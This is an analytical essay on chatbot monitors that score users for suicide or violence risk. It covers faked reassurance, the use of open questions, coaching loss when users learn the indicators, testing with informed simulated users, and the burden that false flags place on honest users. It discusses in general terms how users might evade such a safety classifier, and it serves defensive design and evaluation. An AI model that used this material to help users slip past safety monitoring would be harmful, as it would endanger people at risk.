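A patient user can also fake supporting evidence, perhaps by asking a month's worth of coursework questions that a language model wrote. That takes only a little more effort than typing one sentence. The access programmes for security tools rely on evidence from outside the chat, which is harder to produce, but no equivalent exists for showing that a person is not suicidal.

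### Step four: open questions

The chatbot now asks Ruth what her assignment is about and how her nights have been since Monday. If it asked only whether she was thinking of hurting herself, she would know which answer would end the questioning. These open questions have no obvious safe answer, and what she says depends on her actual circumstances.

An employer's question about last month's overtime works in a similar way. The clinical version is to return to the subject after a denial, as the college counsellors did. The chatbot should also ask directly, as some of the therapy clients who had concealed their suicidal thoughts wanted.

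Ruth replies that the assignment is about medication safety for older patients. She then writes that she has stopped going to her placement and hasn't told anyone. The assignment fits her earlier questions, but the news about her placement is new. Suppose such a disclosure is three times as common among people at acute risk as among others. Her odds then rise to 180 to 999, a score of 15.3%. Her purpose was probably genuine, but she may still be in danger, which a monitor built only to detect lies about the course would have missed.

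Someone who expects the question can prepare an answer, and a language model can supply convincing details, so the monitor shouldn't lower the score much for a specific answer. A vague answer is also weak evidence of lying. People who are exhausted, writing in a second language or hiding from a violent partner may have trouble with a question about their circumstances, or good reasons to avoid it. The validity scales in psychological questionnaires have failure rates based on thousands of patients. A company would need comparable figures for free-form answers before it could score them with any confidence. Until then, the questions are more useful for helping the user than for measuring risk.

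Follow-up questions can also feel like an interrogation. A user who gets three probing questions after mentioning a bad week may decide not to mention the next bad week.

### What silence means

Some users will ignore the questions, and many never write about their feelings. They are not necessarily concealing anything, even though more than half of the people who died by suicide in McHugh and colleagues' studies had expressed no suicidal thoughts when assessed.

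Suppose that 95% of the 1,000 users at acute risk in the earlier example never mention their mood to the chatbot, and that 90% of the other 999,000 don't either. A monitor that flagged users for this silence would catch 950 people at risk and 899,100 who weren't. Its positive predictive value would be 0.11%, hardly better than the 0.10% it would get by choosing users at random. The company would suspect about nine in ten users of hiding something, including people who had only asked for recipes or help with spreadsheets.

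Penalizing users for not answering is worse if the monitor also counts denials against them, because an honest person then has no way to lower their score. A missing answer should therefore leave the score unchanged. Ruth's score would have stayed at 5.7% if she had ignored the questions.

A sudden change is somewhat more informative. If Ruth had confided in the chatbot every night for a month and then stopped, something might be wrong, or she might have started sleeping again. The change could justify a friendly question the next time she opened the app, but it wouldn't be a good reason for contacting anyone else.

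### Step five: two scores for the reviewer

Ruth's case goes to a human reviewer, who can see how the score developed:

| Evidence counted so far | Odds of acute risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Monday's message | 40 to 999 | 3.8% |
| Wednesday's question | 200 to 999 | 16.7% |
| Her earlier coursework questions | 60 to 999 | 5.7% |
| Her answers to the open questions | 180 to 999 | 15.3% |

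The reviewer also sees what the score would be if the monitor counted the user's statement that she is fine. At the old likelihood ratio of 0.17, that score would be about 3%. The reviewer can see from so large a gap that dismissing the case would mean relying on one sentence that nobody can check. At a ratio of 0.88, the score would be about 14%, and the reviewer could stop worrying about the sentence and read the conversation.

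The software can produce the second score by running the classifier again on a copy of the conversation without the statement. This adds almost nothing to the reviewer's work, which is important if the team is as overstretched as the Pulitzer Center reports. But deleting the user's statement may not remove the denial, because a chatbot reply such as "I'm glad you're fine" would still convey it. Another model also has to decide which sentences count as mitigating statements, and it will sometimes be wrong.

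The reviewer therefore needs the complete conversation as well as the scores. Rijo describes how Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators couldn't tell which remarks he had volunteered and which were answers to a question. A score calculated with the user's reassurances removed could similarly mislead a reviewer who didn't have the original text.

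Reviewers who see two scores may also feel pressure to go with the higher one, because wrongly dismissing a case marked 15% is harder to explain than wrongly dismissing one marked 3%. The company could reduce this pressure by having reviewers read the conversation and record a judgement before they see either score.

### How much to publish

A company that adopted this design would have to decide how much of it to explain. It could publish only the general principle, or also the consequences of a flag, or even the exact indicators and their weights.

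The principle is that what users say about themselves can change the reply but cannot clear them by itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for publishing rules of this kind because people need a clear public framework for how AI systems should behave as they become more capable. Publishing the principle also carries little risk, because users who learn that reassurance won't clear them don't learn what would. Some risk remains, since the students whom Berry and colleagues coached got better at hiding symptoms after hearing only general information about validity scales. But those scales worked best on people who didn't know about them, whereas this design assumes that users know.

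The company should give the most detail about what happens after a conversation is flagged, including who may read it, who else may hear about it, what those people will see and how to appeal. Many people who hide suicidal thoughts fear responses that are unlikely, and the company can correct that fear only by explaining what does happen. Someone planning an attack will have access to the same information and may try to sound less definite, but OpenAI's flexible referral criteria already allow for missing details.

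Exact indicators are riskier to publish, because coaching helped people beat psychological tests when it explained how the tests detected them. There is still a serious argument for publishing them. Ruth cannot challenge a score if she doesn't know what produced it, and outside researchers cannot discover that a monitor misreads a dialect or a religious expression if they can't see what it looks for. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced detailed safety policies written as prompts, which developers at other companies can give to an openly available model to turn it into a classifier. The policies are public, so if a developer uses a policy unchanged, teenagers can read the classifier's instructions.

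A reasonable test for an indicator is whether people who know about it would have to give up what they want to avoid triggering it. The request for a dangerous dose passes, since Ruth can't get the amount without asking for it. Monday's message fails because people in her position would learn to leave such remarks out if the company announced that they raise the score. The monitor would then have less evidence, and those people would lose the chance of a caring reply. The company could show indicators that fail the test to outside auditors who agree to keep them confidential.

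OpenAI's current disclosures are mostly general. Its *Transparency & content moderation* names the kinds of tool the company uses, such as classifiers and blocklists, and a user learns almost nothing from this about what to avoid typing. The company's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may be more revealing. According to Rijo, it will include anonymised examples of how violence-related harm shows up on the service, but OpenAI has not committed to particular figures, such as the number of account bans or the error rates of its age prediction. It would be better to publish the figures and leave out detailed examples, because a detailed example of a flagged conversation might help someone evade the monitor and an error rate does not.

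### Milder responses

The reviewer has to act on Ruth's case. Of 100 people with her score, about 85 would not be at acute risk, so the response should be tolerable for them too. Sending a police officer to their door would be dreadful for most of them, and possibly for the 15 or so who are at acute risk.

ChatGPT already uses the mildest responses. It points users in distress to helplines and, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, suggests breaks during very long sessions. A consensual response could go further. The chatbot could tell Ruth that Monday's message and the missed placement are causes for concern, then offer to help her write to a friend or find her college's support service. If she had set up Trusted Contact, the reviewer could also send a short message to the person she chose. The company would take steps she hadn't agreed to only if there were signs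 of immediate danger.

Crawford and Sobel's model and the therapy clients' fear of hospital both suggest that people will reveal more if the response is milder. But a mild response may also help less. What matters is the number of people helped:

people helped = people at risk × share who disclose × share of those whom the response helps

Suppose 1,000 people are at risk and a forceful response helps half of those who receive it. If only 30% disclose enough to trigger it, it helps 150 people. A milder response that helps 30% of its recipients helps more people if more than half of those at risk disclose enough to trigger it. If 60% disclose, it helps 180 people, and if 45% do, it helps 135.

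There is little evidence about either share for chatbots. What people say would make them more honest is not always what does, and some findings suggest that softer consequences are not enough. In Fear and colleagues' study, some British soldiers apparently under-reported on the named form despite a promise that nothing would come of their answers. They may not have believed the promise, or they may have been ashamed. A milder response does not address shame, and promising one works only if users trust the company to keep its promise, which a single well-publicised police visit could stop them doing.

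Mild responses are still the better choice in most self-harm cases, because most people who receive them will have been flagged by mistake, and stronger responses would give people who are at risk a reason to hide it. This argument is weaker when someone has described an immediate plan, since a response that needs their agreement may come too late.

Under changes OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT can end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Bans and police referrals remain for more serious cases. A pause is much easier to reverse than a ban if the monitor is wrong, and it may give an angry person time to calm down. Users can also learn from it roughly how much they can say before the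 system reacts. Ending a chat is milder than calling the police, but it may cut off someone who was talking about violent thoughts because they were frightened of them. The chatbot could instead refuse any help with violence and keep talking.

Gentle treatment might persuade that frightened person to be more open, but it won't persuade someone who wants help with an attack, because they wouldn't get that help if they were honest. With the second user, the company has to rely on the floor and on what the person has asked for and done.

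## Testing a monitor with informed users

A company's own records don't show how many people conceal their risk successfully, so a test of its monitor needs conversations with people whose risk is known from another source. The company could adapt both of the psychologists' designs, the simulation study and the known-groups study.

### Three groups with different information

In a simulation study, the company writes a set of characters, some at acute risk and some not. It assigns them at random to volunteers, or to language models playing users, who talk to the chatbot in character. An uninformed group learns nothing about the monitor. A policy group reads the general description the company publishes, and an indicator group reads the list of things that raise or lower the score.

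Participants need a reason to talk, since anyone can avoid a flag by typing almost nothing. A volunteer playing Ruth could earn a bonus for getting useful advice about her sleep and her missed placement, and lose it if the monitor flags her. To test for dangerous misuse, the company could set a test version of the monitor to treat a harmless subject as restricted, so that nobody has to ask about real weapons. Participants in this test should be able to try again after a refusal, as real users can.

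The main result is the monitor's sensitivity in each group at the same specificity. The specificity has to match because safe users also change what they say once they know the rules. When users in the earlier example learned the clearing rule, false alarms also halved. Part of the fall in sensitivity therefore came from the monitor flagging fewer people of every kind, and a company can partly reverse that by lowering the threshold.

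Coaching loss is the fall in sensitivity divided by the uninformed value:

coaching loss = (uninformed sensitivity − informed sensitivity) ÷ uninformed sensitivity

Suppose each group has 200 characters at risk and 1,000 who are not, and the results are as follows (all invented):

| Group | Specificity at the usual threshold | Sensitivity at the usual threshold | Sensitivity at 95% specificity | Coaching loss |
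|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 95% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Policy | 96% | 70% | 72% | 10% |
| Indicator | 98% | 36% | 48% | 40% |

When users have the list of indicators, the monitor's sensitivity falls from 80% to 48%, a relative drop of 40%. If the list leaked and the company didn't adjust the threshold, the monitor would catch only 36% of the people at risk.

The policy group's result is less certain. The monitor caught 144 of the group's 200 at-risk characters, compared with 160 in the uninformed group, and the 95% confidence interval for that 8-point drop runs from just below zero to about 16 points. The company would need about 440 at-risk characters per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. The larger test is probably worth the expense, because some state laws require companies to publish a general description, and general information was enough to weaken the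 denial scales in Berry and colleagues' study. A company that found a small loss in the policy group and a large one in the indicator group would have good reason to publish the policy and keep the indicators confidential.

A low coaching loss can also make a poor monitor look good. If sensitivity falls from 20% to 19%, the loss is only 5%, but the monitor still misses about four in five of the people it should flag. The company should therefore also report the monitor's sensitivity with informed users.

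### Audits of what chatbots reply

The best-known evaluations of 2026 measure how well chatbots reply to vulnerable users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to play the user and another to score the replies. It combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as reassurance, help with a risky plan or agreement that their symptoms are nothing serious. Each of the 30 simulated users had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. The model playing the user was told to steer the chatbot towards a failure.

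On average, the chatbot's replies to simulated users who minimised their symptoms were more concerning than its replies to users who wanted reassurance, but less concerning than its replies to users who glorified extreme states, grew dependent on the chatbot or wanted help with risky actions. For users with depression, mania or psychosis, however, minimising was among the most hazardous intents. Replies also became more concerning as conversations went on. Replacing one bad reply with a safer version improved the chatbot's later replies, and the improvement was still detectable five turns later.

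Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation on 31 August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model variants released since May 2024. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

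Transluce found almost no cases of the newest models endorsing or facilitating suicide. Those models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining problems mostly arose when a user presented something worrying as a practical task, such as creative writing about suicide or a farewell note. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*.

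Schwettmann's remark is about detection, but both studies score the chatbot's replies, not a monitor's ability to detect concealed risk. Weilnhammer and colleagues accessed the models through developer interfaces, without the safety software that companies may add to their consumer apps. Transluce studied the apps and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, they were not generally safer than the developer versions. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes another test of replies, built with more than 80 licensed experts. The company's internal figures for its safety summaries also concern replies.

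A reply score may even improve when users conceal more. In one experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues took the user's message just before a concerning reply, replaced it with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning. Users who soften their wording to avoid a flag could improve the score in the same way while being in just as much danger.

### Tests with patients who hide something

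VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, comes closer to measuring detection. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked it on 90 conversations with ten simulated users instructed to disclose at a low, moderate or high level. One of the test's five ratings covers whether the chatbot detects potential suicide risk, and another penalises questions that invite the user to say no. The AI judge's ratings agreed well with the clinicians' consensus (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

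If the user says nothing that indicates risk and the chatbot raises no false alarm, the correct rating is "not relevant". The test therefore doesn't cover a user who hides every sign of risk. The clinicians also gave mixed ratings of how well the conversations reflected the intended level of disclosure.

The nearest thing to a test of detection under concealment is MentalAED, a simulated psychiatric intake described in *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One language model plays a patient who may be frank, conceal symptoms or exaggerate them. Another plays the interviewer and keeps a running suspicion score between 0 and 1. When the score passes a threshold, the interviewer asks questions to check whether the patient's story is consistent.

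Zhang and colleagues used 50 cases, of which 12 involved concealment, 13 exaggeration and 25 frankness. They asked people with training in psychology or psychiatry to rate how dishonest the patient seemed in short excerpts. When they divided the excerpts into reliable and unreliable ones by these ratings, the suspicion score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen unreliable excerpt would score higher than a randomly chosen reliable one about 94% of the time. But the correlation between the suspicion score and the full range of ratings was only 0.29. These two results are easiest to reconcile if one of the groups was very small, in which case the high AUC depends on only a few excerpts.

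The comparison also used the wrong standard for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues compared the suspicion score with what the raters believed, even though they had written the instructions and knew which patients were concealing something. A patient who fooled both the interviewer and the raters would have counted as a success for the system.

In a separate and more useful comparison, an interviewer that tracked suspicion and adapted its questions graded the severity of the patient's condition correctly in 76% of cases, compared with 50% for one that worked passively through a list. This is some support for follow-up questions, though the researchers had programmed the simulated patients to trust an empathetic interviewer more. The system also recognised only 41% of the healthy patients as healthy. A system that flags nearly everyone can look resistant to concealment, which is another reason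 to compare sensitivity at a fixed specificity.

A monitor test should also record what happens after a detection. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), an AI interviewer detected safety concerns in simulated patients more often than clinicians did, but explored them less than half as often. In most runs, the patient disclosed passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead, and the interviewer changed the subject.

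None of the patients in these studies were told how the system would score them. No published test from 2026 or earlier appears to compare what a chatbot monitor misses among informed and uninformed users.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users are cheap, and no one is harmed if the chatbot fails them. A company can also repeat the same conversation with every version of its monitor. But simulated users resemble one another far too much. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 language models playing psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total scores on standard questionnaires. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On two common questionnaires for depression and anxiety, they reported nearly every symptom in at least 99% of responses, compared with 47–62% for the real people.

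Part of the explanation is that the models receive little information. A prompt that names one of four levels of severity carries at most two bits. Any other differences between conversations have to come from randomness in the models' answers, and there was little of it. A thousand conversations based on four such prompts may therefore be closer to four patients than to a thousand, and a confidence interval that treated them as independent people would be much too narrow.

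The same study compared the models with 39 uninjured students whom other researchers had told to fake an injury for a tuition discount. At the same total score, these students answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students did. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 37% as often. When told to fake, 15 of the 17 models also raised their total scores and gave more extreme answers, while the human fakers did not raise their totals.

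Those results concern exaggeration, and models may be better at concealing symptoms than at exaggerating them. Simulated patients also tend to give information that nobody asked for, a problem that *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) tries to prevent. An oversharing model would be easy to catch, so the company would underestimate the coaching loss. It would overestimate the loss if the model followed a list of indicators more exactly than a frightened person could. The company would need some human volunteers for comparison to know which error it was making.

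Better prompts help. Models given a real person's symptom profile produced interviews with half to two-thirds of the variation in those profiles. A company could add real patterns of concealment to its prompts in the same way. For example, some therapy clients admitted to suicidal thoughts but hid how close they were to acting on them.

### Volunteers and judges

Human volunteers vary more naturally, but like the students in the coaching studies, they aren't in crisis and have little to lose. The company cannot recruit people who are currently suicidal instead, because it would be asking them to practise hiding from help. People who have recovered from a crisis could help write the characters, and some might choose to take part if clinical support were available.

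In a three-group test, the company knows each character's risk from the script, so it doesn't need a judge to decide whether a flag was right. It may still want one to check that participants stayed in character or that the chatbot replied well. But experts disagree about what counts as a good reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 replies and disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the cases that matter most here. Some raters were consistently stricter than others. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly. Averaging such ratings can produce a standard that none of the experts holds.

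AI judges have the same problem. The judge in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit correlated with individual clinicians at 0.49, better than the clinicians' correlation with each other (0.41) but still modest. A judge built on the same model as the monitor might also miss what the monitor misses, so the company should use a different model for the judge and have people check a sample.

### Real users

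A known-groups study would avoid the problem of acting. It would need evidence from outside the chat of each user's risk, such as hospital records or a later interview, and evidence of what the user knew about the monitor at the time.

An audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot, shows how few confirmed cases a large sample can yield. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians carried out a blinded review of 600 randomly chosen real conversations and confirmed suicidal or self-harm content in six. The audit's AI judge had flagged all six, a sensitivity of 100%, but with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 100%. At the same rate, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find 100 cases. The clinicians also saw only the transcripts, so they would have counted a user who concealed everything as not at risk.

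Outcomes outside the chat are rarer still. Suppose one user in 2,000 is admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt each year. A study would have to follow 200,000 users for a year to include 100 such patients. If only one user in ten had read about the monitor, it would have to follow 2 million to include 100 patients who had. Researchers would also need consent to link private chats to medical records, and the people who hide the most are probably the least likely to give it.

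Successful interventions also distort the result. Suppose 100 users would attempt suicide without help, and the monitor flags 80 of them. If the response prevents half of the attempts in the flagged group, 40 flagged users and 20 unflagged users still make an attempt. Researchers would calculate a sensitivity of 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, although the true figure was 80%. They would also count the 40 people whose attempts the company prevented as false alarms. Withholding help from some flagged users would solve these errors, but no company could defend doing so.

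A smaller, more realistic study could ask people in treatment after a crisis to share their earlier chats and explain what they had left out and what they believed about the monitor. Richards and colleagues set a useful precedent by interviewing patients who had denied suicidal thoughts shortly before an attempt. Such a study can't include people who died, and participants may misremember their reasons, but it could show whether the simulated users hide the same things as real ones.

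### Keeping the test from becoming a guide

Transluce released its transcripts, simulated users and scoring rubrics so that others could check its work. Releasing the same material from a concealment test would be dangerous, because the transcripts of participants who avoided a flag would teach readers how to avoid one. *The Average Patient* is a more cautious precedent. Its researchers released their code for evaluating simulators but reported no method for evading validity checks.

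A company could publish the design, the number of participants, the specificity, the sensitivity in each group and the coaching loss. The successful transcripts, like the indicators, should go only to the outside auditors. A confidentiality agreement won't stop every human volunteer from talking. Showing each volunteer only a few of the indicators would limit what they could reveal, but the test would then underestimate the damage from a complete leak. Simulated users are the better choice for the indicator group despite their faults, because they can receive the full list on the company's own computers.

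Independent researchers could also test the general method on a mock monitor that scores something harmless, such as whether a character is secretly planning a surprise party, and publish everything, including the transcripts. The coaching loss for a party wouldn't carry over to suicide risk, but the experiment would show whether scoring informed users' requests and behaviour is more reliable than scoring what they say about themselves.

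## What resistance to faking costs honest users

Most flagged users who say they are safe are telling the truth. If a monitor stops giving weight to such statements because others might lie, these users lose an easy way to clear up a misunderstanding.

### The price of ignoring reassurance

Once users knew about the clearing rule in the earlier example, it cleared 560 people at acute risk and 7,992 who were not, or about 14 for every person at acute risk. If the company drops the rule, all of them stay under review. At ten minutes each, the extra reviews take about 1,425 hours, or a week of full-time work for 36 people.

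Dropping the rule while it was still secret would have been a much worse trade-off. It would have kept 5,994 people who were not at acute risk under review along with 80 who were, or about 75 for each person at acute risk.

The harm to the 7,992 depends on what happens next. If a reviewer reads the conversation and closes the case, they lose some privacy and probably never find out. A message to a relative may embarrass them briefly. A police visit could get them fired or frighten their children.

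Some honest people will be in this position repeatedly because of their work. A crime writer asks about poisons, a nurse asks about overdoses, and a suicide researcher may paste in interviews with people who wanted to die. Verified access can help a biologist at a university, but a novelist usually has no institution that can confirm they are writing a novel.

### Looking for people who conceal their risk

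A company might prefer to keep believing most users and try to detect the few who are concealing a risk. Suppose 400 of its million users are concealing an acute risk, and it builds a detector with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%, roughly what an under-reporting scale achieves on a psychological questionnaire. The detector flags 200 of the 400. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 999,600 users, or 99,960 people. Only 200 of the 100,160 users it flags are concealing an acute risk, a positive predictive value of 0.2%.

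The detector would need a specificity of 99.98% for half of the people it flags to be concealing something. At that level, it would wrongly flag one in every 5,000 people who are not concealing anything. Examiners who use validity tests usually aim for a specificity of 90%.

The same detector does much better if it checks only the flagged users who have made the mitigating statement, because concealment is far more common among them. Of the 8,552 people in that group, it would correctly identify 280 as concealing and wrongly identify about 799.

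| Policy | People at risk kept or found | Others affected | Others for each person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the statement while the rule is secret | 80 | 5,994 | 75 |
| Ignore the statement once users know the rule | 560 | 7,992 | 14 |
| Search all users for concealment | 200 | 99,960 | 500 |
| Search only flagged users who make the statement | 280 | 799 | 3 |

The option in the last row misses the other 280 people at risk, although it appears to offer the best trade-off. Its figures also depend on the detector being as accurate with flagged users as with everyone else. It may not be, since a severely depressed person who is telling the truth could set off both the monitor and the detector, much as genuine patients often fail validity tests. Nobody has shown that a detector can reach this accuracy in ordinary conversation.

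A suspicion of concealment is also harder to answer than a flag. A user whose dark joke set off the monitor can explain the joke, but one suspected of hiding suicidal thoughts can only deny having them, and someone who was hiding them would do the same.

### How stricter rules raise the social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure social burden as the average cost that people who deserve a favourable result must bear to obtain it:

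social burden = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ]

where c(x, x′) is again the cost of presenting x′ when the truth is x, and y = 1 means that the person deserves the good result. The minimum covers every x′ that the classifier would accept, so the cost is zero for someone it already accepts. E stands for the average.

Suppose a monitor gives each conversation a safety score from 0 to 1 and leaves users alone if they reach a threshold. Three users who really are safe score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each can gain 0.1 by writing one more message of explanation. At a threshold of 0.5, the first user needs one message and the others need none, so the social burden is an average of a third of a message per user. If the company raises the threshold to 0.7, the users need three, one and zero messages, and the burden rises fourfold to 1.33 messages.

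Milli and colleagues proved that a designer cannot avoid this trade-off under certain assumptions. The main one is that looking more deserving takes effort, and looking much more deserving takes more, while looking less deserving takes none. Any rule then works like a threshold on the probability that a person deserves the good result. If the designer gains accuracy by raising the threshold above the level that would be best without gaming, the social burden must rise. The most accurate of the thresholds worth considering has the highest burden, so they recommend that institutions usually choose a threshold between the two extremes.

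They also suggest raising a threshold gradually if people need time to learn how to game it. The first two rows of the table support the same approach for a monitor, where the company could give less weight to a mitigating statement as evidence grows that users know about it.

The theorem does not strictly cover a typed statement, because anyone can add one with almost no effort. As long as the monitor accepts such statements, they place hardly any burden on honest or dishonest users. Once the monitor ignores them, honest users have to rely on something slower, such as a long record of ordinary conversations or an appeal.

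### Who bears the burden

Some people find it harder to explain themselves than others do. Suppose second-language writers need twice as much effort to write each message, but their scores are otherwise the same as everyone else's. Their burden is then twice that of other users, and the gap between the two groups grows from 0.33 to 1.33 when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Milli and colleagues show that such a gap can never shrink as the threshold rises.

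A gap can also arise when the effort is equal but deserving people in one group start with lower scores. In one of their examples, an employer counts the grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful applicants who are not native English speakers. A monitor could similarly misjudge someone who gives short, flat answers because of a limited vocabulary, or someone whose religion has its own way of talking about death. It could also misjudge someone with psychosis who truthfully describes experiences that sound invented.

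In a sample of 301,536 real credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When Milli and colleagues simulated a lender raising its threshold, the gap in the burden of qualifying widened between the two groups. That result relies on an assumption about how hard it is to improve a score.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, reached a similar conclusion independently. Their model has two groups, one of which can change its features more easily, and a designer who must apply one rule to both. Suppose everyone with a true score of 10 or more deserves to pass. People in the first group are willing to raise their scores by up to 4 points, and people in the second by up to 1. A threshold of 14 would classify the first group perfectly, and a threshold of 11 the second. If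 the designer compromises on 12, people in the first group can pass with a true score of 8, so some are wrongly accepted, while people in the second need 11, so some who deserve to pass are rejected.

In their model, the errors always favour the group with lower costs. This holds even when the designer knows both groups' costs, as long as people respond to the rule as well as they can. Among chatbot users, the favoured group might be fluent writers or people who ask a language model how to explain themselves, while people too exhausted to explain anything would do badly. Nobody seems to have measured these costs for a risk monitor, so the model is more useful for predicting who would lose than for estimating how much they would lose.

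Making explanations easier to give may not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues found cases in which a subsidy for the disadvantaged group left both groups worse off and benefited only the designer, who can respond with a stricter rule. Similarly, a company that gave users a form for explaining their purpose might come to expect everyone to fill it out.

A monitor with the same error rate per conversation for every group can still wrongly flag a larger share of people in groups that use chatbots more for emotional support. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that an estimated 19.2% of young people, or about 8.2 million, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, up from 13.1% the year before. Girls and young women were more likely to have done so, and Black youth were more likely to do it monthly. If each such conversation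 has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a person's chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year is 1% with one conversation, 11% with monthly conversations and 41% with weekly ones.

### Whether people would stop confiding

Some people will respond to a stricter monitor by telling the chatbot less. Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, predicts in *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025) that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it started notifying others about them. Freedenthal, who once hid suicidal thoughts from everyone, believes that confiding in a chatbot is better than being entirely alone with such thoughts, provided the chatbot offers support and gives no harmful advice.

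One reader commented that they would switch to a more private model with fewer restrictions. If many people did this, the company could no longer monitor them, and they would lose whatever protection its safeguards gave them. But the evidence for this is a prediction and a blog comment, both from before Trusted Contact existed.

Better evidence comes from the US National Guard. In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), researchers gave 789 personnel two measures of current suicidal thoughts. The personnel knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to military mental health staff, and that nobody would report their answers to the other. Suicidal thoughts were reported by 6.0% on the measure that could lead to a referral and 9.4% on the private one.

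Of those who reported such thoughts privately, 61.5% denied them on the measure that could lead to a referral. But 39.0% of those who reported them on that measure denied them on the private one, so fear of a referral can't explain all the inconsistency. Everyone also took the two measures in the same order, which may have affected the answers.

These figures can be used to estimate how much more effective a notification would have to be to make up for lost disclosure. If chatbot users reacted like the National Guard, about 64 of every 100 who would have confided in private would still do so (6.0 ÷ 9.4). Notifying someone would then help more people only if it helped those 64 more than 1.6 times as often as a private conversation would. For the army brigade leaving Iraq, which filled out routine and anonymous forms, the threshold is 3.9 times. Chatbot users may be less easily deterred than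 soldiers, who have careers to protect, but they can also leave more easily.

The case for intervening anyway is that a private conversation may not be enough, as it was not for Sophie Rottenberg. Experts quoted in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) consider human connection critical to preventing suicide. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Even if half of them stopped, someone might still reach the remaining 500,000 or more.

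How much good the private conversations do also matters. On balance, Americans think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, though many are unsure (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). People who use them this way are more positive. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had turned to AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and three-quarters of all respondents often found the conversations helpful.

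But 54% had also experienced at least one of three potentially harmful chatbot behaviours: normalising something harmful, discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. The share was 90.5% among the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. Some of the conversations that a monitor deters might therefore have harmed the user.

The survey also suggests why some users would want to keep a chatbot from contacting anyone. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, had a practical and quite possibly realistic fear of being hospitalized with nobody else to look after him.

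Varadarajan and colleagues asked the participants to rank six replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts. Three offered crisis resources or a handoff to a person, and three focused on continuing the conversation. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the first three from the average rank of the other three, so a positive score, up to a maximum of 3, means that participants preferred resources or a handoff. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year scored 1.30, those with such thoughts 0.54, and those with at least two markers of risk 0.07.

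A score near zero means that the people at greatest risk had, on average, hardly any preference, not that they rejected outside help. Participants as a whole were split on immediately connecting the user to a human, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last. They were already using AI for support and were reacting to a hypothetical reply, so their answers can't show how many users would stop confiding if a company notified someone.

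Teenagers have less choice about who learns that they self-harm or think about it. In *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, more than 1,000 adolescents aged 13 to 17 reported that they most often told friends about these thoughts and behaviors. An alert to a parent may therefore reach someone the teenager had decided not to tell. The parent may still be the right person to know, particularly in an emergency, but the alert could make the teenager less willing to tell anyone in the future.

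### When candour gets a worse reply

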